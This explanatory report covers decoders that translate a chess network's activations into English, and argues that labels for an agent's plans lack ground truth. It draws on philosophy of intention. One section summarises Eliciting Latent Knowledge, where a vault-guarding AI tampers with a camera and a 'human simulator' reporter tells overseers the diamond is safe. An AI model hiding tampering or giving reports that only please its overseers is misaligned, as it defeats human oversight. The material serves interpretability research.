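# The missing ground truth for an agent's plans when training language decoders

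## How a language model is trained to read a game-playing network

A neural network that plays chess takes in a position and outputs a move without giving reasons. In 2026, two research groups connected such networks to language models so that a person could ask questions in plain English and get answers that draw on the numbers the chess network computes internally. If White has a bishop on g5, for example, a person might ask "Which piece is on g5?" or "What is the network trying to achieve?"

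A few lines of code can answer the first question. Chess programs store a position as a line of text in Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN), which lists the contents of every square, and a program can look up g5 and return "white bishop". It can do the same for millions of positions without a mistake, so correct training answers are easy to produce. The answer to the second question can't be looked up. A FEN string records the pieces, the side to move and a few details such as castling rights, but neither it nor the record of the finished game includes the player's plan.

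In this report, the agent is the chess network, and the decoder is the language model that answers questions about it. The agent's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a position. A label is the answer the decoder should give, in training or in a test. A label counts as ground truth if it is correct by construction or if someone can check it exactly. For example, "white bishop" is ground truth for what is on g5.

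### The agent and its activations

The word "agent" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, acts, receives a reward and adjusts its behaviour to receive more. A state is the situation the agent faces, here a chess position. An action is something the agent can do in that state, here a legal move. The reward in chess is the result of the game. A policy assigns a probability to each action in a given state. A value is an estimate of how much reward will follow from a state, in chess the chances of a win, a draw and a loss.

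Both of the 2026 systems read Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source recreation of DeepMind's AlphaZero. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes how Leela is trained. The network starts from random settings and plays games against itself using Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a procedure that repeatedly simulates continuations and counts how often it visits each move. The network has two outputs, called heads. Training pushes the policy head towards the distribution of moves the search produced, and the value head towards the result of the game. The improved network then makes the next round of searches stronger, and the cycle repeats. In the run that supplied the paper's data, the search examined 600 nodes for every move.

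The network can also play with the search switched off. It can choose the move with the highest policy probability, which takes a single forward pass (one run of the computation from input to output). Or it can try each legal move and keep the one that leads to the best value, which takes one pass per legal move. Monroe and colleagues measured a 191-million-parameter network at 2374 Elo points (the usual chess rating) by the first method and 2466 by the second. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess for an older Leela network, also limited to one pass per position, though the two scales are not comparable. A network that moves after one pass is called a bare network. It is harder to find out what a bare network is planning, because it leaves only activations, whereas a search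 produces a tree of positions that a programmer can print out.

Leela is a transformer, the type of network that also underlies language models, and it handles the 64 squares of the board the way a language model handles the words of a sentence. Each square has its own list of numbers, which every layer of the network updates. In the version that one of the 2026 systems uses, the list is 1,024 numbers long and the network has 15 layers, so processing one position produces 65,536 numbers per layer and close to a million in total. Jenner and colleagues found that information about a move typically seems to be stored on the squares the move involves, but the numbers come without labels for what they represent.

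### Labels and the training loss

Supervised training means giving a model inputs together with the right answers and adjusting its parameters until its own answers match. For a decoder, each training example has three parts: the agent's activations on some position, a question, and a label. The quantity that training reduces is the cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,q,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\sum_{t}\log p_\phi\big(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, q,\, h(s)\big)$$

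Here *s* is a position, *h(s)* the agent's activations on it, *q* the question and *y* the label, split into tokens (words or pieces of words) *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on. 𝒟 is the set of training examples, and *φ* is the set of parameters that training may change. For each token of the label, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the decoder gave it, given the question, the activations and the earlier tokens. If the token is "bishop", for example, a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Training adjusts *φ* to lower the average loss.

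The formula is the same whether a program computed *y* from the board or somebody guessed it. If *y* was computed, a lower loss means the decoder states more correct facts about the board, but if *y* was guessed, it means the decoder reproduces the guesses better.

### The recipe's origin in language models

The method began with language models that read other language models. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) introduced the task of answering open-ended questions about a model's activations. They fine-tuned a decoder for it, much as language models are trained to answer questions about images. Labels were difficult to get because there is no existing collection of activations with true descriptions.

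*LatentQA* works around the lack of ground truth by controlling the input. A "control prompt" instructs the target model to behave in a particular way, such as talking like a pirate, and the researchers record the resulting activations. Because they know the instruction, they know roughly how a question about the model's tone or persona should be answered. A proprietary language model wrote both the control prompts and the question–answer pairs, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research. The conference abstract of *LatentQA* describes the result as "pseudo-labeled". The term is apt because the label describes the instruction, and one has to assume that the activations contain what the instruction asked for, which seems safe in the pirate example.

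Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, turned this into a general-purpose tool. An Activation Oracle is a language model that accepts activations as a second kind of input next to text. Its prompt contains the number of the layer that the activations came from, a row of placeholder tokens (plain question marks, in practice), and a question. After the second layer of the oracle, the software adds one recorded activation vector **v** to the oracle's own internal vector **h** at each placeholder:

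$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \|\mathbf{h}\|\,\frac{\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

The fraction keeps the direction of **v** and discards its length, and the factor in front rescales it to the length of **h**, so vectors from different layers arrive at a similar strength. Training used about a million examples of three kinds. Some were Pan and colleagues' questions about system prompts. Others were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive, adapted from seven existing classification datasets. In the rest, the oracle had to supply the words just before or after the passage that produced the activations. Training an oracle built on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B took only 10 hours on one H100 chip.

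In all three kinds, the researchers had the answer before they recorded any activations, because it was in the prompt, in an existing dataset or in the surrounding text. They also had the answers for their tests. One test used models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. Because a person had picked the word, the researchers could count how often the oracle named it correctly. It did so 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier technique that looks inside the model.

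An Activation Oracle also has an advantage over a chess decoder. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) defines the oracle as a lightly fine-tuned copy of the model it reads, so the activations arrive in a format close to its own. A chess network has never processed a sentence. Its vectors differ from the language model's in length and in what each dimension means, so they have to be translated before the language model can read them.

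### Two decoders for chess

That something is the bridge, a set of new parameters between the agent and the language model. The two chess systems place it differently.

*Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) introduces QUEEN, which connects a chess-playing agent to a language model. The agent is a 240-million-parameter Leela network, and the language model is SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters and almost no chess training. Leela receives a position as a FEN string, and the system keeps the activations from every layer. SmolLM3 receives the question as text. QUEEN adds a cross-attention block before every other layer in the first 32 of SmolLM3's 36 layers. At each word, the block compares a vector computed from the language model's current state with a vector computed from Leela's activations for each of the 64 squares, and weights each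 square by how well the two match. It then adds a weighted mixture of information from the squares to the language model's state. Layer *i* of Leela feeds the block before layer 2*i* of SmolLM3, so SmolLM3 receives chess features in the order Leela computes them.

Each block has a gate, a single number that scales the block's contribution and starts at zero. The language model therefore begins training as if the bridge did not exist, and the gates move away from zero only as far as that lowers the loss. While the decoder learns to answer questions about the board, the parameters of both Leela and SmolLM3 stay frozen. Training changes only the bridge and the vocabulary entries for some new tokens, one for each of the 64 squares and one for each of the 12 kinds of piece. Bhaskar and colleagues added these tokens because SmolLM3 splits up square names inconsistently and because words like "bishop"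 and "knight" also have meanings outside chess.

The bridge has about 470 million parameters, nearly twice as many as the agent it reads. A smaller design, with 83 million trainable parameters, turned the activations into 64 extra "words" at the front of the prompt. It did about as well on the easier questions and a few points worse on the hardest, but it worked only when Bhaskar and colleagues also trained the language model.

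The other system, LLAMIA, comes from *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent* (Harini S I, Singh and colleagues, 2026). It takes activations from a single layer, the fourteenth of Leela's 15, as a vector of 1,024 numbers. A small three-layer network called LatentBridge converts this vector into 32 vectors of the size that the language model (Qwen3, in versions with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters) uses for its own words. These 32 "state tokens" are inserted where the model outputs a request for them, and Qwen3 then attends to them as it does to other tokens in the text. The model can make further requests in the middle of an answer, including for positions that have not arisen. To do this, it plays a move on an imaginary board, has Leela process the result, and receives 32 new tokens.

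LLAMIA's training has two stages. In the first, Qwen3 stays frozen and only the bridge changes, under the loss given above with the agent's own move as the label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Stage 1}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,\pi(s))}\,\log \pi_\theta\big(\pi(s)\mid \mathbf{z}_s,\ \text{prompt}\big)$$

Here *π(s)* is Leela's move in position *s*, **z**ₛ the 32 state tokens, and *π*_θ the language model. In the second stage, reinforcement learning replaces the labels. The system writes complete answers and receives a score on tasks such as predicting human moves or commenting on a game. Training adjusts Qwen3 and the bridge together. Harini S I and colleagues also fitted the same kind of bridge to KataGo, a network that plays Go, so the design does not depend on chess.

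Both systems keep Leela frozen throughout training. If training could also change Leela, the easiest way to lower the loss might be to alter its activations until they contained convenient answers. The decoder would then be describing an agent that its own training had produced.

### What a program can check

Bhaskar and colleagues train QUEEN on questions about the board before they teach it about good moves. Code writes every question, then computes and verifies the answer. There are 13 tasks. Seven are static and concern where the pieces stand: what is on a given square, where a given piece is, what stands on a file, a rank or a diagonal, how many pieces of each type there are, and how much material each side has. Six are dynamic and concern what the pieces can do: legal moves, attackers and defenders of a square, captures, checks, ways out of check, and whether the position is checkmate.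 Both the static and the dynamic tasks are applied to the current position and to a future one, which makes four types of question.

| Type | Example question | Correct answer | Accuracy on unseen positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static, current | Which pieces are on the g-file? | White pawn g2, white bishop g5, black pawn g7, black king g8 | 99.97% |
| Dynamic, current | Which pieces can give check to the black king? | The white bishop on d3, by going to h7 | 98.97% |
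| Static, future | After White's bishop moves to h4, which pieces are on the fourth rank? | White pawn d4, white bishop h4 | 99.97% |
| Dynamic, future | After White's pawn moves from e3 to e4, which pieces attack or defend d5? | White's knight on c3 and pawn on e4 attack it; Black's queen on d8, knight on f6 and pawn on c6 defend it | 96.07% |

Training covers the question types in a fixed order: current static, current dynamic, future static, future dynamic. Each stage includes a few earlier questions so that the decoder does not forget them. When Bhaskar and colleagues skipped these questions and trained directly on explanations, the resulting model's estimated rating was 514 instead of 1782, and the share of tactical puzzles in which its first move avoided a mistake fell from 73.9% to 1.3%.

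In the last two types, "future" refers to the board after a sequence of one to eight moves that the question itself supplies. The decoder has to work out that board. In the third example, it must move the bishop from g5 to h4 and read along the rank. The answer is the same whether or not Leela would ever play that move. The 99.97% therefore measures how well the decoder keeps track of a board through a given sequence of moves, a skill that language models often lack. It does not measure how well the decoder can tell which moves the agent plans to make.

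Other researchers who want exact chess labels have set nearly the same limit on what they label. *Playing Dumb* (2026) studies a network that imitates human players of different strengths. It uses 172 yes-or-no chess concepts, of which 128 are about control of individual squares and the rest are about king and queen safety, tactical patterns and positional structure. Code computes all 172 from the current board, with no search and no human or machine annotator. As the paper explicitly acknowledges, the concepts therefore do not measure planning over several moves.

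In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026) check chess commentary by breaking each comment into single claims and sending each claim to a chess tool. In one example, a comment says that a queen move to e4 centralises the queen, attacks a bishop on b4 and prepares to go in along the e-file. The tools confirm the first claim and reject the other two, since the queen does not attack b4 from e4 and a pawn on e5 blocks the file. But explanations about plans, they write, "cannot be fully reduced to computation alone", and their accuracy score leaves out purely strategic claims. To judge whether a comment catches the important ideas, they compare it with annotations by strong human players. That standard suits commentary, whose readers want to understand the position, but it would suit a decoder poorly, because a grandmaster's account of the position need not match anything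 inside Leela.

The lookup for g5 works because the board determines the answer, whoever is playing. No equivalent program exists for the question "what is the network trying to achieve?" A strong engine can calculate the best continuation, but that is also a fact about the position and would be the same if a different network were playing. A program that computed this agent's plan would have to take in the agent's activations and return the plan, which is exactly the function the decoder is supposed to learn. All of the nearly one million numbers can be read, but nobody can write down the correct *y* for them. Anyone who wants to train a decoder on this question has to use something else in place of the correct *y*.

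## What a plan is and how it differs from a predicted future

A substitute for the missing label is hard to judge until we say what the label would describe. This is easier to see in a small maze than in chess.

An agent starts at one end of a corridor. After six squares, the corridor forks into two equally long branches, with key A at the end of the left branch and key B at the end of the right. The exit is a locked door beside the starting square. Either key opens it, and the agent earns its reward by going through. The agent can see the whole maze from the start.

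Suppose that in a maze, an agent going to key A makes the same first six moves as an agent going to key B. A decoder reads the agent's activations at the third step, and someone asks which key the agent is going for. Neither the layout of the maze nor anything the agent has done so far determines the answer, so if there is an answer at this point, it lies inside the agent.

### Three conditions for planning

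In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) needed a definition of planning for an agent that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid, and one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Researchers usually say that an agent plans if it consults an explicit model of its environment and picks the actions with the best predicted long-term results. The Sokoban agent is "model-free", meaning it has no such model, so the usual definition would have ruled out planning without any investigation.

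Bush and colleagues therefore call plans "sequences of potential future actions" and say that an agent plans if it meets three conditions:

1. It forms plans.
2. It evaluates them by predicting their consequences.
3. The plans influence what it does.

In the maze, an agent meets the first condition if it represents something like "corridor, left, key A, back to the door", perhaps along with the corresponding trip to the right. It meets the second if it predicts where each trip ends, for example that a wall blocks one of them. It meets the third if that prediction affects which way it turns at the fork. The definition allows any method of prediction, including a tree search or a few layers of a neural network.

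Each condition needs its own evidence. Bush and colleagues tested the first by looking for representations of future actions or their effects inside the agent, and the third by altering those representations and watching what the agent did. Their evidence for the second is weaker. They show examples in which the agent seems to drop a short route that turns out to be infeasible and adopt a longer one, or to reassign a box to a different target. They call these cases suggestive, which seems right, because an agent that evaluates its plans would revise them in this way, but a network that merely sharpened a rough first guess might look similar.

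The definition is pragmatic, as Bush and colleagues acknowledge, and it needs two adjustments before it can serve as a label. It includes every sequence the agent considers, even those it rejects, but someone who asks which key the agent is going for wants to know which plan it has adopted. It also covers only sequences of actions, and an agent might settle on key A before working out the steps. A plan is therefore an internal representation of future actions or subgoals that the agent has formed and that guides its behavior. A sequence that the agent is still considering or has rejected is a candidate.

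### Bratman on commitment

In *Two Faces of Intention*, the philosopher Michael Bratman (1984) calls humans "planning creatures" and argues that an intention is more than a combination of desires and beliefs. He could rationally want to play basketball and finish a paper today while knowing he can't do both, but it would be irrational to intend both. Intentions have to fit together because people use them to coordinate what they do over time.

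Plans also settle questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the example of someone who finds Daytona Beach and Poughkeepsie equally attractive for a holiday. Once she intends to go to Daytona Beach, she can stop deliberating and book a hotel, though booking only makes sense if she doesn't expect to change her mind. The two keys are like the two holidays. Neither is better, so an agent can't choose between them by evaluating them further, but it can already have chosen one.

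Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans, whose details people fill in later. That supports counting "get key A" as a plan before the route exists. But he also requires an intention to resist reconsideration, which the three conditions do not. The Sokoban agent runs three rounds of computation before each move, and the three conditions allow a plan to appear in one round and vanish in the next. This looser standard works for a decoder as long as every label is marked with the moment it refers to.

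Bratman also points out that "plan" is ambiguous. It can mean a state of mind or an abstract structure, such as a "partial function from circumstances to actions". A policy is very close to such a function, so every agent with a policy has a plan in the abstract sense, however mindless the policy is. The label has to describe a plan in the first sense, a state that the agent is in at a particular time.

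### Anscombe on prediction

The same words can express an intention or a prediction, so Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, distinguishes the two by the kind of justification people give for them. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, explains this with a student who says, "I am going to fail this exam." If someone asks why and she replies that she has failed every other exam in the class, she was making a prediction and has given evidence for it. If she replies that she wants to annoy her parents, she was expressing an intention and has given a reason for acting. A decoder's answer "The agent is going to fetch key A" is ambiguous in the same way, since it could describe the agent's plan or predict what the agent will do.

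Another of Anscombe's examples applies better to a maze-running network, which can't be asked for its justification. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998), when a list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects his list, while the shopper changes what is in the basket.

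Suppose the floor at the fork is slippery and the agent, heading for key A, slides one square into the right-hand branch. An observer who had predicted key A may now predict key B, as the detective would, but an agent that plans to get key A has a reason to turn round. One slip wouldn't prove much, because a good planner that slid most of the way to key B would take key B instead. But if the agent keeps correcting small slips, its representation of key A is working like the shopper's list.

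Some philosophers hold that an intention is a kind of prediction. On David Velleman's early view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) explains, intentions are expectations that bring about their own fulfilment. Bratman objected that people also expect to trip over a step or mispronounce a word, and that Velleman's theory seems to imply these expectations would motivate them just as strongly. The dispute bears on neural networks because a network might use the same numbers to represent where it will go and to steer itself there. By the third condition, a decoder that read those numbers would be reading the plan, because they affect the network's moves. If the network used them only to estimate its reward, and they had no effect on its moves, they would be a forecast.

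Philosophers disagree about whether a plan always includes a prediction. Bratman describes intending to stop at a bookstore on the way home while knowing that he may forget, because he tends to go into "automatic pilot" on his bike. He plans to stop but has no belief either way about whether he will. Other philosophers, including Paul Grice and Gilbert Harman, have held that intending to do something requires believing that one will do it. If they are right, every plan includes a prediction, but there could still be predictions without plans.

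### Four answers that resemble a plan report

At the third step in the corridor, a decoder could say several true things about the agent without reporting its plan.

| Answer | What it describes | What makes it correct |
|---|---|---|
| "It has settled on key A." | The plan | A representation in the agent that guides its turn at the fork |
| "It will end up with key A." | A predicted future | The agent later picks up key A |
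| "It should turn left." | A recommended move | No other move is better |
| "It is trying to get through the door." | The goal | Getting through the door is the outcome its plans serve |
| "It was told to fetch key A." | A remembered instruction | Somebody gave it that instruction |

The plan and the predicted future can differ even when the forecaster makes no mistake. For example, the designer might add a gate after training that shuts off the left branch in six runs out of ten, just as the agent reaches the fork. The agent never encountered the gate in training, so it still sets out for key A every time and goes to key B only when the gate shuts. At the third step, the best forecast is therefore key B, which is right in six runs out of ten, but the correct report of the agent's plan is key A in all ten.

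A recommended move depends on the maze, so it can differ from what the agent plans to do. If the branches are equally long, neither direction is better, but the agent may have chosen one. If the left branch were shorter, "turn left" would be good advice, but a badly trained agent might still plan to go right. People also act against their own recommendations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention describes a smoker who concludes that he ought to quit but decides to keep smoking.

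Asking why repeatedly, as Anscombe does, helps separate plans from goals. In her best-known example, a man moves his arm up and down to pump water, and he pumps water to refill a house's supply. Similarly, the agent in the maze turns left to get key A, and it gets key A to open the door. Agents with different plans can share the same final goal, so naming that goal doesn't tell them apart. A chess decoder that always answered "it is trying to win" would be right about nearly every position, and it wouldn't need any activations to give that answer.

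A remembered instruction is probably the easiest of the four to confuse with a plan, because it too is stored in the agent. Suppose a sign at the start reads "fetch key A". An agent that has learned to use signs will probably still carry that information at the third step, and a decoder could find it. But the agent may not have begun to work out a route, or it may have learned to remember the sign without obeying it. The labels Pan and colleagues used for language models have this weakness, since they describe the instruction the model received. Anscombe deliberately defines "prediction" broadly enough to cover orders and expressions of intention as well as estimates of the future. If the agent told itself "You are going to fetch key A", the sentence could be any of the three.

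### Hard cases

In chess, a player in check may have only one legal reply, which they would make under any plan. Similarly, the agent in the corridor has to walk forward whichever key it wants. The third condition must therefore require only that a different plan would have led to a different action at some point where the agent had a choice, not at every move. If every remaining move is forced and the agent represents the whole sequence correctly, the representation changes nothing, so by the third condition it is a forecast. One could reasonably reply that the agent has a plan and no opportunity to depart from it, so a test set would do better to leave such positions out.

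An agent that always turns left at a fork compares no routes and represents no keys. It will pick up key A in every run, and anyone who has watched it a few times can predict this at the third step with complete confidence. It fails the first two conditions, so "it is planning to get key A" would be false, even though "it will get key A" is always correct. A policy can be much more elaborate than this and still be a reflex. Bush and colleagues didn't take their agent's skill at Sokoban as proof of planning, because a complicated set of learned rules of thumb might have produced it.

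When the gate unexpectedly shuts, the agent abandons its plan to fetch key A and turns towards key B. The record of the run shows that it walked down the corridor and fetched key B. The correct label for the third step is still key A, because later events can show that a plan failed but can't change what the plan was. Anscombe makes the same point about people in a passage that Speaks quotes: a man can form an intention and then do nothing about it, because something prevents him or he changes his mind, and "the intention itself can be complete".

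Outcomes that the agent foresees but doesn't aim at are harder to distinguish from plans, because the three conditions don't exclude them. Suppose a tile in the left branch switches off the lights, which doesn't affect the reward. An agent that evaluates the left branch by its consequences may well represent that the lights will go out. A decoder could read this from the activations and accurately report that the agent expects the lights to go out, but it would be wrong to add that the agent is trying to switch them off.

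In a version of Anscombe's pump example with the same structure, the man learns that the water is poisoned but keeps pumping, and says he didn't care about the poison and was only doing his job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention holds that he poisons the household intentionally although he doesn't intend to. Anscombe is more reluctant to call the poisoning intentional, because the man's answer isn't the kind by which she defines intentional action. Another of her remarks is more useful for a decoder. She says that someone who does one thing in order to bring about another can't also accept that the first won't lead to the second. This suggests checking whether the agent still turns left when it can see that turning left won't lead to a given outcome. It does when we disconnect the light switch but not when we take key A away, so the plan label should include key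 A and leave out the darkness.

Finally, an agent may hold several candidates at once. Bush and colleagues found their Sokoban agent extending many parts of its plan in parallel, working forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Bratman imagines a person in a comparable position, who plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. The games are difficult, there is a reward for hitting either target, and he knows the machines are linked so that he can't hit both. He hits target 1 through skill, so he hits it intentionally. But if he intended to hit it, he must also have intended to hit target 2, because he was trying just as hard there. He would then have had two intentions he knew to be incompatible, which would be irrational, yet his strategy was sensible. Bratman concludes that he didn't intend to hit either target, and perhaps intended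 only to try for each.

Someone who labelled that episode by its result would write "he intended to hit target 1", which Bratman's argument implies is false. In the maze, an agent doesn't need to choose a key before the sixth step, so at the third step the correct answer may be "it hasn't decided". A forecast of 50% for each key doesn't convey this, because an observer would give the same forecast for an agent that had already chosen a key if the observer couldn't tell which one.

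### When the correct answer is "no plan"

The left-turning agent has no plan, so the question "What is the agent planning?" wrongly assumes that it has one. The same could be true of much more capable agents. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in several networks trained on Sokoban and in one trained on a simplified Pac-Man, but they say it remains an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. They also say that Jenner and colleagues found evidence of look-ahead in Leela but didn't investigate a wider capacity to plan. A bare chess network might look ahead in some positions and respond to others by pattern recognition, in which case it would have a plan on some moves but not on others.

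Purposeful behaviour doesn't show that an agent has a plan either, because behaviour can serve an end without one. Ants build nests and cats stalk birds, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action accepts that both are acting in a way that a fire burning a log is not. The entry also describes a tradition, going back at least to Plato and Aristotle, that separates the intentional actions of humans from what other animals do. Behaviour can serve an end without a plan whether or not one accepts that separation.

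If every label names a key, a decoder lowers its loss by always naming a key, and it will name one even for the left-turning agent. The training data therefore has to include examples whose correct answer is "no plan". That answer has to be separate from "undecided", which means the agent is still weighing candidates, and from "I can't tell", which means the decoder can't determine the agent's plan.

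Correct examples of "no plan" may be easier to obtain than correct plan labels. A researcher can build an agent too simple to form a plan, such as a small network that outputs "left" at every fork, so the "no plan" label is correct by construction. Large networks are harder to label this way, because a search that finds no plan may have missed one. But simple agents differ from large ones in many other ways, so a decoder might learn to recognise small networks instead of the absence of a plan.

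One reply is that all this demands too much, and that a functional notion of intention, one that comes in degrees, is enough. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) use such a notion in *Intention-aware policy graphs*. They assume that an auditor can't look inside the agent. The auditor watches it act, describes each situation with a few simple predicates, and counts how often the agent takes each action and where the action leads. The result is a graph of situations connected by probabilities. The auditor then proposes things the agent might want, such as to deliver soup, and the method computes how strongly the agent intends each of them at a given moment. An adjustable "commitment" setting controls the balance between how reliable the explanations are and how much of the behaviour they make interpretable. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues grant that attributing intentions in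 this way may not be completely right formally, but defend it as practical because people do it to one another all the time.

Anscombe offers some support for starting from behaviour. She says that what a man actually does is the first thing to consider in finding out his intentions, though most people assume that it is the last and that one has to look into his mind. Speaks replies that, if this is an argument about what intentions are, it confuses how people find something out with what the thing is. Physicists learn about electrons from blips on a measuring device, but electrons don't depend on the blips. He thinks she is better read as wanting to explain intentions for the future in terms of intentional action.

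An auditor trying to anticipate an opaque agent may need only the behavioural number. That number can't serve as the label for a decoder that reads activations, because it is the same for any two agents that behave alike. Suppose a second agent considers both branches but, because of some quirk of its training, always settles on key A. In the original maze, its runs are identical to those of the left-turning agent, so both get the same score, though only the second agent has a plan. More varied tests would reveal this existing internal difference. If a wall blocked the left branch, the planner would go to key B and the left-turning agent would get stuck.

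The reply is more convincing if the degrees apply to the three conditions themselves. An agent can consider two candidates or twenty, predict their consequences one step ahead or thirty, and let the result affect its action slightly or completely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention describes proposals for "partial intentions", by analogy with partial beliefs. Bratman's account already identifies intentions by their function. None of this requires the agent to be conscious. A label could then record how strongly the agent leans towards key A, and researchers could agree on the measurements while disagreeing about how much is enough to call it a plan. The left-turning agent would still score zero, because it considers no candidates and predicts no consequences.

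## Why a decoder can fit its labels without reading a plan

Suppose researchers train a decoder on some substitute for the missing plan labels, and it gives the expected answer for nine out of ten new positions. Two different kinds of decoder could get that score. A plan reporter decodes the agent's own plan representation from the activations into words. An outcome predictor uses the activations only to determine where the pieces are, predicts what will probably happen, and phrases that prediction as a plan.

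Training may produce an outcome predictor because activations usually encode the position, and a capable language model can work out a likely continuation from it. The training loss depends only on the answers, so two decoders that give the same answers have the same loss, however they arrive at them.

### From activations to a plausible plan

Leela receives the position as its input, and QUEEN's near-perfect answers about the current board show that a decoder can recover it. A board position can also be recovered from a network that never sees a board. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small transformer that learned to predict legal Othello moves from lists of moves, without being given the rules. Probes recovered the full board from its activations, and when researchers edited this internal board, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. A network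 could in principle discard squares that don't affect its move, but an outcome predictor mostly needs the squares that do, and those are the least likely to be missing.

A decoder can acquire the chess skill needed to work out a continuation. After the board questions, Bhaskar and colleagues improved QUEEN's explanations in seven rounds. In each round, the model analysed the positions after its top candidate moves, combined the analyses into an explanation of the current position, and then trained on that explanation. Its estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697. The procedure suits QUEEN's purpose, which is to explain its own moves, but it doesn't require Leela to have a plan. A decoder can therefore learn to write about plans by analysing positions. QUEEN had Leela's activations to help it, and Bhaskar and colleagues report that frontier language models play considerably worse. But an outcome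 predictor only has to match the labels about as often as a plan reporter would, which doesn't require playing like a grandmaster.

Suppose White's queen and bishop both aim at h7, and the agent plans to give mate there. Any decent player would expect this plan. If a plan reporter and an outcome predictor each give the label a probability of 0.9, each has a loss of about 0.1 on this example. If they agree like this on the whole training set, the loss doesn't favor either. Their predictions differ only where the agent plans something that the position doesn't suggest, and a strong agent probably does that less often than a weak one.

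The best reason to hope that a decoder reads Leela's plan from its activations is that working out the plan independently takes a lot of computation. A small language model like the one in QUEEN can't easily look five moves ahead, so if the activations already contain the answer, copying it may be the easiest way to lower the loss. This argument is persuasive for the next move, because the policy head computes its move probabilities from the network's last activations, which must therefore contain the move in a nearly finished form. It is less persuasive for the rest of the plan. A decoder could copy "queen to h5" from the activations and add "intending mate on h7" because that is usually why queens go to h5. A reader couldn't tell which part was copied and which was guessed.

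### Translators and simulators

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, described a problem with the same structure. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions and carries out the series whose predicted video looks best to people. Some actions would produce a good video by tampering with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering somehow to predict the video correctly, but the video doesn't show the tampering.

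Their first proposal is to attach a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer honestly in cases they can't follow. Training might produce a "direct translator", which converts the predictor's internal picture of the vault into human terms. It might also produce a "human simulator", which predicts what a person would conclude from the actions and video alone. Both answer every training question correctly, so they have the same loss. If somebody tampers with the camera too cleverly for people to notice, the translator's answers reveal the tampering, while the simulator still answers that the diamond is safe.

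A plan reporter corresponds to the translator, while an outcome predictor resembles the simulator because it ignores the agent's own computation and uses only what an outsider could see.

Christiano and colleagues add that if the labelers ever make a mistake, training will favor the simulator, which copies the mistake. This could matter a great deal for plans. Suppose a strong player writes the labels after studying each position, and they match the agent's real plan in 95 positions out of 100. A decoder that imitates the player gives every label a probability of 0.9, for an average loss of 0.11. A decoder that faithfully reports the plan gives 0.9 to the 95 matching labels and, say, 0.01 to the other five, for an average loss of 0.33. Training would therefore push the decoder away from reporting the agent's plan.

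None of this proves that training will find the wrong decoder. Christiano and colleagues construct a hypothetical case in which it could, but they say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find, and they consider it plausible at first sight that translation is the more natural solution. Their argument shows only that a low loss isn't evidence of translation. Their question, whether the diamond is on its pedestal, is also easier than a question about a plan. It concerns the outside world, which they explicitly contrast with claims about what an AI is "trying" to do. People can be certain of the answer in the simple cases, whereas nobody can be certain of Leela's plan even in a simple endgame.

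### What language-model decoders turn out to read

Researchers have checked whether decoders that read language models can fit their labels without the activations. A language model's input is text, so researchers can give the same text and question to a model that receives no activations and see how much worse it does than the decoder.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, ran this comparison on two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Ministral. They call information privileged if one can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. Their decoder followed the method of Pan and colleagues, and the questions came from a test used in earlier work to evaluate such decoders. For example, the text might mention the United States, and the question would ask for its currency. The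 text-only model had no special training for the task.

| What the questions are about | Decoder with activations | Same model with text only |
|---|---|---|
| Real facts, Llama 3.1 | 64% | 64% |
| Real facts, Ministral | 61% | 68% |
| Invented people with typical traits, Llama 3.1 | 33% | 15% |
| The same people with shuffled traits, Llama 3.1 | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Invented people with invented traits, Llama 3.1 | 0% | 0% |

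Each figure is an average over six kinds of question. On real facts, the activations gave no overall advantage. To find out how a decoder could answer without privileged information, Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild the input text from one layer of activations. An ordinary Llama given only the rebuilt text again averaged 64%. The decoder could therefore have been recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge.

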